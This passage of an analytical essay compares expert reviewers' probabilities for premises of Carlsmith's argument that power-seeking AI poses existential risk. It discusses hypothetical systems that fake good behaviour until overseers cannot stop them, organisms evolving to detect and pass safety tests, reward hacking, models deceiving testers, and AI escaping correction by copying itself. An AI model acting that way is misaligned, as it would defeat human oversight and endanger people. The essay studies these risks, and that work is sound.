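Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel agreed with Carlsmith's 80% but disagreed about the reasons. Aschenbrenner told Open Philanthropy that the argument from usefulness persuaded him most. He thought that systems that only answer questions would probably still need human labour, so explosive economic growth might require APS systems, and the incentive to build them would be enormous. Garfinkel found the argument from available techniques most convincing and rejected the usefulness argument in its strict form. He told Open Philanthropy that a version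 of AlphaGo that can't plan could play as well as the standard one if it had enough experience to learn from. Carlsmith replied that some tasks leave no time for that much experience, such as landing on a new planet and working out how to build a car from unfamiliar materials.

Thorstad gave 20%. He wanted a clearer account of agentic planning and of how much a system must understand about the world to count as strategically aware. The awareness requirement matters a great deal for Incentives, because fewer jobs need an APS system if the requirement is strict. For example, a program that plans deliveries for a warehouse can be very profitable without understanding anything about governments or its own off switch.

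Anonymous 1, Anonymous 2 and Nanda each gave 50%. Anonymous 1 thought that demand for machine-learning products might slow down. Nanda objected mainly to other parts of the report, including a discussion of deployment that he thought relied too much on rational cost-benefit analysis and too little on human biases. If Nanda had given 80%, the product of his six probabilities would have risen only from 9% to 14%. The same change would have raised Anonymous 1's from 2.3% to 3.6%.

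### What planning is, and whether a fixed network can do it

Garfinkel's doubts about usefulness came from a different idea of planning. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he started from a system's policy, the rule it uses to turn inputs into actions. Trial and error in the real world can improve a policy, and so can a simulation that predicts how other policies would perform. He used "planning" to mean improving a policy through a simulation inside the system. In principle, then, a planner can't do anything that a learner couldn't do after enough real experience. He thought planning would often be far more efficient because it makes up for a lack of experience.

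This also made him sceptical that planning would emerge as a byproduct of sophistication. In a feedforward network, information passes once from input to output. Garfinkel didn't see how such a network could plan, however large it was, if its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stayed fixed. Carlsmith thought it could. He was interested in how a system decides what to do in a particular case, and a fixed network might simulate the results of several actions and choose among them without changing its policy.

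In the comments below Carlsmith's collection of reviews, Garfinkel and Kokotajlo discussed AlphaGo, which combines neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. Garfinkel said that without the search, the network might still play as well as a human, but it would not be thinking in the same way, because giving it more time on a move would not produce a better one. Kokotajlo suggested that a large enough network with enough training would end up doing something like search internally. Garfinkel granted that this was conceivable in a looser sense of planning, but only with a very large number of layers, since planning usually takes many steps in sequence. Another commenter disputed that the number had to be very large, citing experiments in which researchers had trained the benefits of search into a network with a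 modest increase in its size.

Carlsmith then proposed a test to distinguish the two kinds of planning, both of which people generally do. A system gets a problem, runs its simulations and answers, then gets the same problem again. If the simulations from the first attempt can improve the second, the system does what he called "Ben-planning". "Joe-planning" requires only that the simulations help determine the first answer.

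The distinction between Ben-planning and Joe-planning affects how dangerous a system might be. Garfinkel thought planning could let a system develop a harmful strategy without anyone noticing, whereas a Bond villain who had to learn world conquest by practice would give himself away early. Carlsmith agreed that Ben-planning is scarier, since the system can change its behaviour without new data. But he thought Joe-planning was enough for his argument, because a newly trained system with better models of the world than its predecessors could notice that power would help it and immediately act on that.

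Soares required even less for a system to count as planning. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave the example of designing a tiny machine out of proteins. He argued that a model trained to predict the position of every atom will spend most of its computation on atoms that don't matter to the design, while a system that produces a working design must focus on the few that do. Soares called this planning in pursuit of an objective. If he is right, anyone who wants AI to do the hardest engineering already has an incentive to build planners. Carlsmith was fairly sympathetic, but asked whether such a system would plan about anything else, since squirrels bury nuts for the winter without having a general strategy for surviving it.

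Garfinkel said the most relevant evidence on whether planning emerges by itself would be models that perform dramatically better with more time to think. Developers have since released language models that do better on hard problems when they write out a long chain of reasoning first. These models take their own earlier output as input, which fits Garfinkel's suggestion that a basic form of recurrence (feeding earlier results back in) might be enough for planning. But developers deliberately trained them to reason at length, so they are weaker evidence that planning appears as a byproduct.

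### If both premises were certain

Suppose everyone were certain of both Timelines and Incentives. (The superforecasters later gave these premises 80% and 90%.) Each person's product would then consist only of their answers to the remaining premises. For Garfinkel this is

15% × 50% × 30% × 75% ≈ 1.7%,

about four times his original 0.4%. The table shows the same calculation for everyone who answered enough questions.

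| Person | Timelines × Incentives | Original product | Product with both premises certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 69% | 44% | 63% |
| Lifland | 59% | 30% | 51% |
| Nanda | 33% | 9.0% | 28% |
| Levinstein | 49% | 11% | 23% |
| Wallace* | 8% | 1.7% | 21% |
| Carlsmith | 52% | 5.1% | 10% |
| Tarsney | 44% | 3.5% | 8% |
| Anonymous 1 | 45% | 2.3% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
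| Garfinkel | 24% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Thorstad | 15% | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

(*Wallace skipped Catastrophe, so his products stop at Disempowerment.) Soares's two remaining steps, at 95% each, give 90%.

Wallace's product changes the most, rising more than twelvefold to twice Carlsmith's, so his low overall estimate came mainly from doubting that the systems will be feasible in time. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel remain well below Carlsmith. Kokotajlo's product is now 37 times Garfinkel's, down from 108 times, but the gap between them grows from 43 to 61 percentage points.

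This calculation keeps everyone's later answers fixed, but reviewers might change those answers if they learned that APS systems had arrived early. A reviewer's answer on Alignment Difficulty covers every date by which the systems might become feasible, from the 2020s to 2070. Aschenbrenner told Open Philanthropy that his longer timelines were an important part of his optimism about alignment, because he expected people to have much more experience and many other AI tools by the time dangerous systems came. If the systems came sooner, he might give higher answers. As a hypothetical example, if he raised Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 60% and Disempowerment from 20% to 40%, his 2.6% would become 7.8%.

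If APS systems become feasible in 2065, only five years remain before the 2070 deadline for people to deploy them and for failures to grow into a catastrophe that counts under the premises, compared with forty years if they become feasible in 2030. An earlier date would therefore tend to make the later premises more probable, although it would also give people more time to correct mistakes.

Wallace doubted that people would teach AI systems their goals through anything as crude as training data. If developers built an APS system early, mainly by training a larger model on more data, he would have been wrong about how such systems get made and would have less reason to keep his 30% on Alignment Difficulty.

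## Alignment Difficulty: whether safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones

Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that this premise seemed to be the most important point of disagreement. The reviewers' probabilities for it range from Thorstad's 0.1% to Anonymous 1's 80%, and Soares gave 95% to a similar claim.

The premise is that building a safe APS system will be much harder than building an unsafe one that people would still deploy. Some difference is almost guaranteed, because a safe system has to meet an extra requirement beyond working at all. Carlsmith notes that, similarly, it is easier to build a plane that flies than one that flies safely in many conditions. Whether the premise holds therefore depends largely on what counts as "much" harder, which the questionnaire did not quantify.

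The unsafe system also has to be attractive, because people rarely buy machines that visibly fail. If developers can't give cleaning robots the right objectives, Carlsmith expects them to have trouble selling the robots, so he doesn't expect many homes to end up with robots that kill the cat. People might still deploy a system they suspect is unsafe for the profit, to keep up with a competitor, or because they expect any trouble to be small. Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that this part of the report changed his views the most, so his 15% doesn't come from expecting developers to be careful.

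### Carlsmith's case for 40%

Carlsmith divides the safety task into two parts. Designers have to give the system objectives that don't lead to misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs, and keep it from receiving inputs outside that set. The larger the set, the less they need to control which inputs the system receives.

A flawed objective may have nothing to do with power, so Carlsmith links the two through instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different goals would have reason to seek power as a means to them. Money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal. In his version, if an APS system plans in pursuit of a flawed objective on some inputs, we should expect by default that it would also seek power in misaligned ways on some inputs. He presents this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

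Carlsmith's example is a simulated game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI ran. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take control of blocks and ramps and lock them in place so that the seekers couldn't use them. Carlsmith drew only limited conclusions from this because the environment was simple, it was unclear how much the programs planned, and nobody was trying to discourage them from taking control of objects.

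He then gives two reasons why objectives may come out flawed. One is that developers usually reward a proxy, something that tends to accompany what they want, and a capable system can find ways to get the reward without doing what they want. A program that earned points for hitting green blocks during a boat race drove in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Another program, trained on human ratings to grasp an object, learned to place its hand so that it only looked as if it was grasping. Such mistakes are easy to fix in weak systems, but they get harder to fix when people can no longer follow what the system is doing, or when it can influence the people who rate it. Carlsmith adds that a sophisticated system would probably understand what its designers wanted, and that the difficulty is getting it to pursue that for its own sake.

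The other reason is the problem with search, which can arise even if developers reward exactly the right thing. In machine learning, developers mostly search for a system that scores well and don't set its objectives directly. Suppose they train a program to reach the exit of a maze, and every training maze has a green arrow next to the exit. The program may learn to look for green arrows. In a new maze with the arrow somewhere else, it would navigate skillfully to the arrow instead of the exit. Carlsmith also uses the larger example of evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want things like sex and status, and they use contraception.

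How often APS systems would learn the wrong objective is an open question, but Carlsmith thought three things could make it more likely. The wrong objective may be simpler to learn than the right one, and it may give faster feedback. Also, if doing well in training leads to deployment and more influence, many different objectives would give a strategically aware system a reason to do well.

The third possibility makes testing much less informative. Carlsmith mentions an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from replicating too fast. After each mutation, his program measured the organism's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomised the test inputs to make the environment harder to recognise, the organisms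 evolved to perform certain tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test and then replicated faster. These organisms had no strategic awareness, whereas an APS system with a flawed objective could work out for itself that it should look safe.

Despite all this, Carlsmith gave only 40%. He thought full PS-alignment would be very difficult but found the practical standard harder to judge, because there are several ways to meet it. Developers could build systems with short-term objectives, which leave little time for gathering power to become useful. They could build specialists, such as a system that is excellent at cancer research but very bad at hacking. They could also limit a system's options, much as a company wouldn't give a contractor its bank password. But customers will want help with long-term projects, specialists are less flexible, and a system that is good enough at hacking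 can get around limits on its access.

### Whether a flawed objective calls for power

Garfinkel accepts one form of instrumental convergence. He told Open Philanthropy that for the vast majority of possible objectives, defined over a detailed enough model of the world, the best course of action would involve harmful ways of gaining power. But he didn't see why this should hold for the objectives that developers would actually produce.

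His first example is a system that developers train mostly through human feedback. They don't want it to hurt anyone or use doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They penalise anything close to violence in many different situations, so the system learns a broad aversion to violence. But the training environment has only one fire exit, and the system learns to avoid only that door. In a new building, it walks through fire exits but never hurts anyone. It is misaligned but doesn't seek power. It can recognise the advantages of violence and still avoid it, because it rates violent plans very low.

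Carlsmith found Garfinkel's fire-exit example useful. The system in it is missing a constraint, and caring too little about fire exits doesn't give a system much use for power. He roughly distinguished objectives about what happens in the world, which seem closely connected to power-seeking, from objectives about how to act, which don't. His report deliberately covered both, and he said he should be clearer about the difference. He also thought Garfinkel might be right that it would be simpler to ask how likely an APS system is to seek power, without first asking whether it is misaligned in some way.

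Garfinkel's next example is a couch potato, a person who plays video games at home, runs errands, sometimes sees friends and does little else. This person makes plans and knows how the world works. Yet building such an agent would sound nearly impossible if we described the task as giving it the right objectives, like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object so that their forces exactly cancel and it stays put. Garfinkel didn't think a couch potato's behavior depends on such a delicate balance. He suspected that when people hear the word "objectives", they imagine a single-minded agent and then conclude that harmless agents must be rare.

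Carlsmith agreed that his talk of objectives was one of the parts of his argument most likely to mislead. But he pointed out that most couch potatoes would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so they do seek power when it takes little enough effort. The system in question would also have to outperform humans at something like science or hacking. Carlsmith therefore asked how hard it is to build a harmless superintelligent couch potato, since great ability could make even modest wishes dangerous. He conceded that excellent scientists can be a lot like couch potatoes in other respects, and that it isn't hard to imagine making them better at science without making them more inclined to seek power.

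### What training rewards

Garfinkel used the toy car to try to find out where the danger arises. The car can't plan. It can turn its engine on or leave it off, and if the engine is on, it can choose among many speeds. Turning the engine on is the right first step for nearly any goal about where the car should go, so it represents gaining power. But if people give negative feedback whenever the engine starts, the car will soon learn to leave it off. Giving the car a thousand times as many speeds would make the engine far more useful without making the training any harder. Carlsmith thought the example was useful despite its simplicity.

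Garfinkel considered two ways a realistic case might be worse, and told Open Philanthropy that neither convinced him. The first is that there are too many kinds of bad behaviour to penalise each one. A system that has learned to avoid doors marked "EXIT" in green paint may still walk through one marked in red. But he thought it would take an enormous failure to generalise for a system to try to conquer the world after people had consistently penalised every form of coercion.

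The second is that people reward bad behaviour by mistake, as the raters did when a program only appeared to grasp an object. Garfinkel imagined training that gradually turned a helpful personal assistant into a competent world conqueror. Along the way, the system would have to make clumsy attempts at conquest, commit small acts of violence and display skills that no assistant needs. People would have to reward this behaviour repeatedly without recognising it. A few raters being fooled by a robot hand is weak evidence that this would happen.

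Garfinkel also thought the evolution example was weaker than it looked, because human ancestors often gained from violence and manipulation. He recalled high-end estimates that the average person who passed on their genes may have committed about a quarter of a murder. Developers would almost never reward an AI system for murder, and they might regularly reward it for letting people switch it off. Given humans' history, he said, it would be strange if they didn't seek power. He found it reassuring that most people are unwilling to disembowel an acquaintance for something they cherish, even though evolution sometimes rewarded violence. He could easily imagine an AI system being similarly unwilling to disable its own off switch.

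Carlsmith replied that this might well work and was one of his main sources of optimism, but he had doubts about how to specify what to penalise. If developers train a system never to murder, it may instead take the nearest action they forgot to forbid, such as freezing people cryonically. They also can't penalise everything that resembles power-seeking, because they want the system to keep running and to learn useful information. The most serious doubt is whether the aversion would survive as the system became more capable, because even a prohibition that works perfectly today could fail later.

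Garfinkel also compared exploding trousers with crashing planes. Exploding trousers are easy to make by putting gunpowder in the pockets, but no sensible way of making trousers produces them by accident. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it. He considered it an open question where "a useful AI system that is very unlikely to kill everyone" falls between safe trousers and a safe plane. Carlsmith liked the example and said that people worry largely because they think power-seeking is a natural failure for a strategically aware planner. He wrote that "things are really looking up" if instrumental convergence is false.

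### Good behaviour from a system that is waiting

Carlsmith's main answer to Garfinkel was that training could go wrong even if raters never rewarded visible misbehaviour. He was much more worried that they would reward good behaviour that comes from bad motives. Suppose developers train a system to do science, and early in training it acquires the objective of learning as much science as possible. It could learn more with more resources, and people might be in the way. But the system understands its situation well enough to see that trying to take power now would fail, so it behaves well until people can't stop it. Its good behaviour earns excellent feedback, which also reinforces the scheming behind it. Nobody sees the clumsy intermediate attempts that Garfinkel expected to give the system away.

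A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether such a system makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a system is only waiting, and testers run ten independent tests that a genuinely safe system always passes. If a waiting system never slips, ten clean results leave the probability at 15%. If it slips on one test in five, it passes all ten with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the probability that it is waiting falls to

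(0.15 × 0.107) / (0.15 × 0.107 + 0.85) ≈ 1.9%.

So the same tests can be much more reassuring to someone who expects APS systems to deceive clumsily at first than to someone who expects them to deceive flawlessly.

The order in which a system learns things also matters. In Carlsmith's story, the system acquires an ambitious objective first, then becomes strategically aware and protects that objective from further training. If the system instead acquires a firm aversion to coercion before it can plan a deception, as in the fire-exit example, it has no reason to deceive anyone. Neither Garfinkel nor Carlsmith had evidence about which order is more likely in an APS system.

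In his replies to Garfinkel's review, Carlsmith acknowledged that a system deceiving its overseers while it waits is "a pretty specific kind of story". It requires the right sort of objective, incentives that favour waiting, and overseers who miss the deception. He said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen. Garfinkel partly agreed with him, since he already thought that planning could hide a harmful strategy while it developed. But he remained confused about how much weight to put on this possibility and wanted more analysis than the report offered.

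Some of the gap between 15% and 40% may come from the wording. Garfinkel noted that he was unsure what counts as PS-misaligned and had assumed "some minimum level of seriousness", but Carlsmith's definition has no such minimum. A police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys instructions could count, an example Carlsmith credits to Garfinkel. If less serious cases count, more systems are unsafe and safe ones are harder to build, so Garfinkel might have given a higher probability under Carlsmith's definition.

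### Thorstad's demand for a positive argument

According to Carlsmith's summary of the reviews, Thorstad wanted more of a positive argument for instrumental convergence, a complaint he develops in a June 2026 paper. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the idea, argued that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. In his 2024 working paper, Thorstad separated these two claims, calling the first Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit.

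Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several values may likewise refuse to sacrifice the others for one. Even Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, is too weak to support the conclusion, since an agent can pursue some power without pursuing much, as most people do when they want a salary but not to rule the world. Thorstad therefore argues that the case for catastrophe needs a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

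Thorstad then considers whether misalignment could supply the missing support. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. To be dangerous, a system would have to put far too little weight on human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed the loss. Existing examples of flawed training are much milder than this. One program learned to put a bucket over its head so that it would no longer see unwatered tomatoes. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that many of these programs were very simple, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding the keys is a mistake.

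Thorstad also tried an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI system with the goal of curing cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with only that goal. When he asked whether it would infect everyone, the model answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

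This is good evidence against the idea that developers will have to give powerful systems crude goals, which the systems will take literally. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do given the chance. Carlsmith had already distinguished between understanding what people want and pursuing it for its own sake, and he expected capable systems to understand. A system that was hiding its goals until it could act on them would also refuse to give people tumours when asked. Thorstad recognises that misaligned systems may have reasons to hide their goals, but he answers that nobody has shown those goals would be extreme enough to matter.

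Carlsmith observed that few people devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This example and the bank robbery are both convincing, and they are compatible because people take power when it is easy and doesn't conflict with anything else they care about. The important question is whether an AI system would have other values strong enough to stop it from taking power, and examples about humans can't settle that.

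Human restraint has causes besides good values. *AI Survival Stories*, in a set of responses to critics, argues that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only if both sides have roughly comparable power. People may not be able to deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. This is a reason for caution about Levinstein's point, as Carlsmith summarises it, that humans aren't especially power-seeking. It answers Thorstad less well, because his bank robber already expects to get away with the robbery.

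### Counting the goals that favour power

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between states, each of which gives it some reward, and they define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the total reward the agent could collect from s onward if it acted perfectly. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit. E is the average over the different rewards the agent might have. In this sense, a state has a lot of power if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

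Their theorems imply that states with more options tend to have more power, and that moving toward them tends to be the best choice. For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room and then choose between outcomes B and C. If the three outcomes (off, B and C) are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order, switching off is best in two of the six possible orders and entering the room is best in the other four, so staying on is best for "most" goals. With 99 outcomes in the room instead of two, entering it would be best in 99% of the possible orders.

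Thorstad has three objections. The first is that the theorems don't show that an agent would harm people. An agent that keeps its options open, or puts itself in a good position to achieve its goals, might have the goal of saving whales, so we would need to know more about what it wants. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, studied agents with randomly selected desires and did find some biases, such as toward leaving less to chance and preserving their desires. But Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, because there would be fewer others to interact with.

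The second objection is that the supposed danger would be too easy to remove. Designers could replace the single off state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room still has two outcomes, the method from the small example puts the best outcome in Dreamland about 98% of the time. If this would work, there is an easy fix. If it would fail because a sensible agent would realise that the Dreamland states are all much the same, it is hard to see why the number of states other than off should affect the agent's choice either.

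Thorstad's third objection seems the strongest. The proof shuffles the rewards among the outcomes and counts how many arrangements favour power, but training doesn't assign rewards this way. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but Thorstad would still rather help her, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, the number of possible dangerous goals is weak evidence of how often a reasonably good training process will produce one.

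The same objection applies to part of Carlsmith's argument. He suggested that search may tend to find systems that behave well for instrumental reasons, partly because many objectives would motivate good behaviour instrumentally and few would motivate it intrinsically. This tentative argument also relies on the number of objectives, so it needs some account of which ones training favours. Carlsmith began to give one by suggesting that wrong objectives may be simpler or give faster feedback.

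None of these arguments supports a probability as low as Thorstad's 0.1%. He concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but a claim can be quite likely even if the leading arguments for it fail. His paper also sets a higher standard than Alignment Difficulty, where the unsafe systems need only be ones that would seek power in misaligned ways on some input. The trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human control are part of the next two premises. Someone could agree with Thorstad about catastrophic power-seeking and still think that systems that wouldn't seek power in misaligned ways on any input will be much harder to build. His objections fit better with his 0.5% for Disempowerment.

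### Whether capability and safety come together

Wallace doubts that APS systems will come early because building them may require understanding AI goals and motivations. The same reason supports his 30% here. If building them does require that understanding, safe systems would not be much harder to build than unsafe ones, even if both were extremely hard.

Carlsmith doubted that building a system requires understanding it. In machine learning, developers choose a network's size and how to train it, then run experiments to find out what they have made. Carlsmith observed that they can train larger networks without waiting for ongoing research into how the networks work. This is still a fair description. Language models have become far more capable since Wallace wrote, and Thorstad, who is critical of the pessimists' argument, still lists the difficulty of interpreting them as a real problem.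 Wallace could reply that building an APS system will take more than this approach, but his argument would be easier to defend if understanding had so far kept up with capability.

According to Carlsmith's summary, Anonymous 1 similarly thought that making AI more capable might require better control over how it makes decisions. Yet Anonymous 1 gave this premise 80%, compared with Wallace's 30%, and the optimism appears only in the 10% for High-Impact Failures. Either the two reviewers gave the same idea very different weight or they applied it to different premises.

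Carlsmith's summary of the pessimistic reviewers gives their conclusions more often than their arguments. He reports that Kokotajlo, who gave 75%, thought alignment was likely to be difficult. He also lists an "argument from minimal deference to pessimists", which presumably means that even people who disagree with the pessimists should give them some weight. For example, someone inclined to say 15% who gives a quarter of the weight to a person at 95% will end up at 35%. But by the same method, a pessimist who gave some weight to Thorstad would have to lower their estimate.

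Lifland also gave 75%. According to Carlsmith's summary, one of Lifland's objections is that people might deploy systems that aren't even superficially attractive, which the premises don't cover. Carlsmith's report describes a related case, in which a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence before anyone decides to deploy it. Both cases affect the overall estimate but not the probability of this premise.

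In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares called Carlsmith's overall figure of 5% much too low. According to Carlsmith's summary, Soares expects civilisation to respond so incompetently that people could fail at alignment even if it isn't all that hard. His 95% is therefore difficult to compare with the other answers. If a modest gap in difficulty is enough to defeat incompetent developers, Soares can be almost certain of failure without being almost certain that safe systems are *much* harder to build. Garfinkel and Soares may disagree more about how well people will handle the problem than about how hard it is.

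### What the behaviour of newer models adds

The reviewers who answered in 2021 had very few systems to learn from. In a later assessment, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one researcher revisits several ways dangerous systems might arise, which he had first assessed two years earlier. The first is pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text. He considers it increasingly unlikely that this stage alone will produce a coherent misaligned model, though he and his colleagues already thought it unlikely at the beginning of 2023.

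He is more worried about reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for its results. Resources and power help with tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, so enough training on such tasks could select for agents that seek both. He had earlier given this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. That is one person's judgement, but it suggests that whether this premise holds may depend on how developers train their systems. Text prediction is closer to the case Thorstad describes, a system that learns from nearly everything people have written, while rewarding long-term results is closer to Carlsmith's science AI. Commercial demand for agents that can run long projects pushes developers toward the latter.

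By 2026, developers and outside testers had caught language models deceiving people and taking unauthorised actions. (Incidents outside tests bear mostly on whether people can contain and correct failures, which the next premises cover.) These findings count against the optimistic view that all misaligned behaviour is about as easy to avoid as exploding trousers, since ordinary training has produced some of it. They also weaken the reassurance in GPT-4o's answer about cancer, because a model that can explain why something is wrong may do it anyway. But Garfinkel's comparison was about systems that kill everyone, and Thorstad's was about the pursuit of catastrophic power, both of which are far more extreme than lying to a tester.

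The findings are also hard to turn into a probability for this premise. Testers often look for situations that provoke bad behaviour, whereas practical PS-alignment depends on the inputs a system actually receives. And the premise is about relative difficulty, which a count of failures doesn't measure. It would support Garfinkel if developers could stop the deception with a little more training and keep the model just as useful, and Carlsmith if the only models that stopped were ones nobody wanted to use.

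A third outcome, in which developers penalise the deception and tests then find none, would be the hardest to interpret. Garfinkel would expect this result because he thinks consistent feedback works, while Carlsmith would expect it from a system that had learned what the tests look for. More tests of the same kind couldn't distinguish between these explanations unless a deceptive system made a mistake. Carlsmith hoped that researchers might learn to read a system's objectives from its internal states, which would give them evidence that doesn't depend on its behaviour.

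## High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe: what follows deployment

A developer who deploys an unsafe APS system may still stop it before it does much harm, which Carlsmith calls correction. This is easy if staff at a lab notice that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut it down, but much harder if the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment both depend on how well people would correct such systems, the first before the damage passes a trillion dollars and the second before nearly everyone permanently loses power. Catastrophe is a more ethical question about whether an unintended loss of power would have to ruin the future.

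### Carlsmith's account of correction

Weak systems are easier to stop than strong ones and worse at predicting when people will stop them. Carlsmith therefore expects warning shots, smaller failures that reveal the danger while there is still time to correct it. People might catch early systems lying to them, breaking out of contained environments or taking resources without permission. He would prefer these incidents to happen early, when they are easier to control and researchers have time to learn from them. He didn't count GPT-3's false statements as warnings of the most worrying behaviour, because a system has to understand a lot about its own situation before it can behave well in tests while planning to seek power later.

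In 2020 Garfinkel argued that if progress is gradual, people should see signs of a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably wouldn't keep building systems that repeatedly failed in alarming ways. Carlsmith thought it overoptimistic to rely on this. Recognising a problem doesn't solve it, and a fix may remove only the failures people can see. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect.

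Warning shots may become rarer as systems improve, even if no one has solved the underlying problem, because a capable system can predict which attempts to gain power would fail. People could then conclude that earlier systems failed because they were stupid. Carlsmith adds that a system may learn how useful power is at about the same time as it learns to avoid getting caught. The period of clumsy, open attempts would then be very short, even if AI improved slowly overall.

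Even after a clear warning, developers would still have the same reasons to deploy systems they suspect are unsafe. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, and the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He admits that harm from AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to its source. Anonymous 1 thought the comparison misleading because far more people and companies can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems.

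A system that escapes correction at first still has to compete for power. Its chances depend on its opponents as well as its own abilities, and Carlsmith expects those opponents to be better equipped than in 2021, partly because they will have their own AI tools. Hacking skill helps only if the system can beat the defences in place at the time. More computing power would let a system run many copies of itself, but chip factories cost billions of dollars. Developing new weapons could require laboratories, workers and experiments that people might notice. But a system could pay or deceive people into working for it, take over factories that already run without workers, or earn money by selling useful services. Copies of the same system might also coordinate much better than people.

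Many misaligned AI systems could shut humans out of power even while competing with each other. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans, although no single human or institution rules the world. He also doesn't assume that AI will suddenly leap ahead or improve itself in an explosive loop, but a rapid rise in ability would give people less time to respond.

After a serious failure, companies might recall products, legislators might pass laws, and governments might agree on bans that were previously unthinkable. Carlsmith calls these responses corrective feedback loops and thinks they could well be enough to avert catastrophe. He notes that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, probably too much. He thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted that nuclear weapons would spread further than they have. People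 have also refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

These loops could fail if AI improves faster than institutions can react, for example because AI systems do much of the research. They could also fail because of an alignment tax, the money or ability a developer gives up by choosing the safer method. If the tax is high, people who defend themselves with safe systems will be weaker than the unsafe systems they face. Some systems may also behave well for years after deployment, until other failures have disrupted society enough to make seeking power worth the risk. Shah, summarising the argument in the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that correction seems to require humans to be at least about as powerful as the misaligned systems, and that any solution has to keep working as the systems improve.

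Carlsmith's 35% chance that High-Impact Failures is false comes mostly from warning shots, from possible limits on what the systems can do and how far ahead they plan, and from the strong incentives everyone has to avoid mistakes on this scale. He then puts a 60% chance on people preventing complete disempowerment even after such a failure, since damage equal to six Hurricane Katrinas is far short of the loss of all human power. But he thinks a world with that much damage would already be in serious trouble.

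### The same optimism at different steps

Multiplying a person's answers on High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment gives the probability that correction fails completely, once the first three premises are true.

| Person | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares* | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% |
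| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Anonymous 2 | >80% | far below 1% | below 1% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |

(*Soares chose these two figures "off the cuff" while discussing the six-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.)

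Anonymous 1 thinks a trillion-dollar failure is unlikely but would almost certainly lead to disempowerment, while Aschenbrenner expects the failure but thinks people would probably contain it. Their joint figures are still close, at 9% and 13%. The five people from Carlsmith down to Anonymous 1 are all within a factor of three of each other in the last column, even though their answers range from 10% to 65% on High-Impact Failures and from 20% to 90% on Disempowerment.

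A made-up example shows how 10% and 90% can belong together. Suppose there is a 90% chance that companies and governments respond well to small failures, in which case a trillion-dollar failure has a probability of only 1%. Otherwise they respond badly, and its probability is 90%. The overall probability of such a failure is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 9.9%.

But if a high-impact failure happens, the probability that people are responding badly is 0.09 / 0.099, or about 91%. Someone who thinks people will lose control if and only if they respond badly should therefore give about 10% for High-Impact Failures and about 90% for Disempowerment. Anonymous 1 may not have reasoned exactly this way, but did expect warning shots and feedback loops to prevent high-impact failures. A trillion dollars of damage would be strong evidence that these safeguards had not worked.

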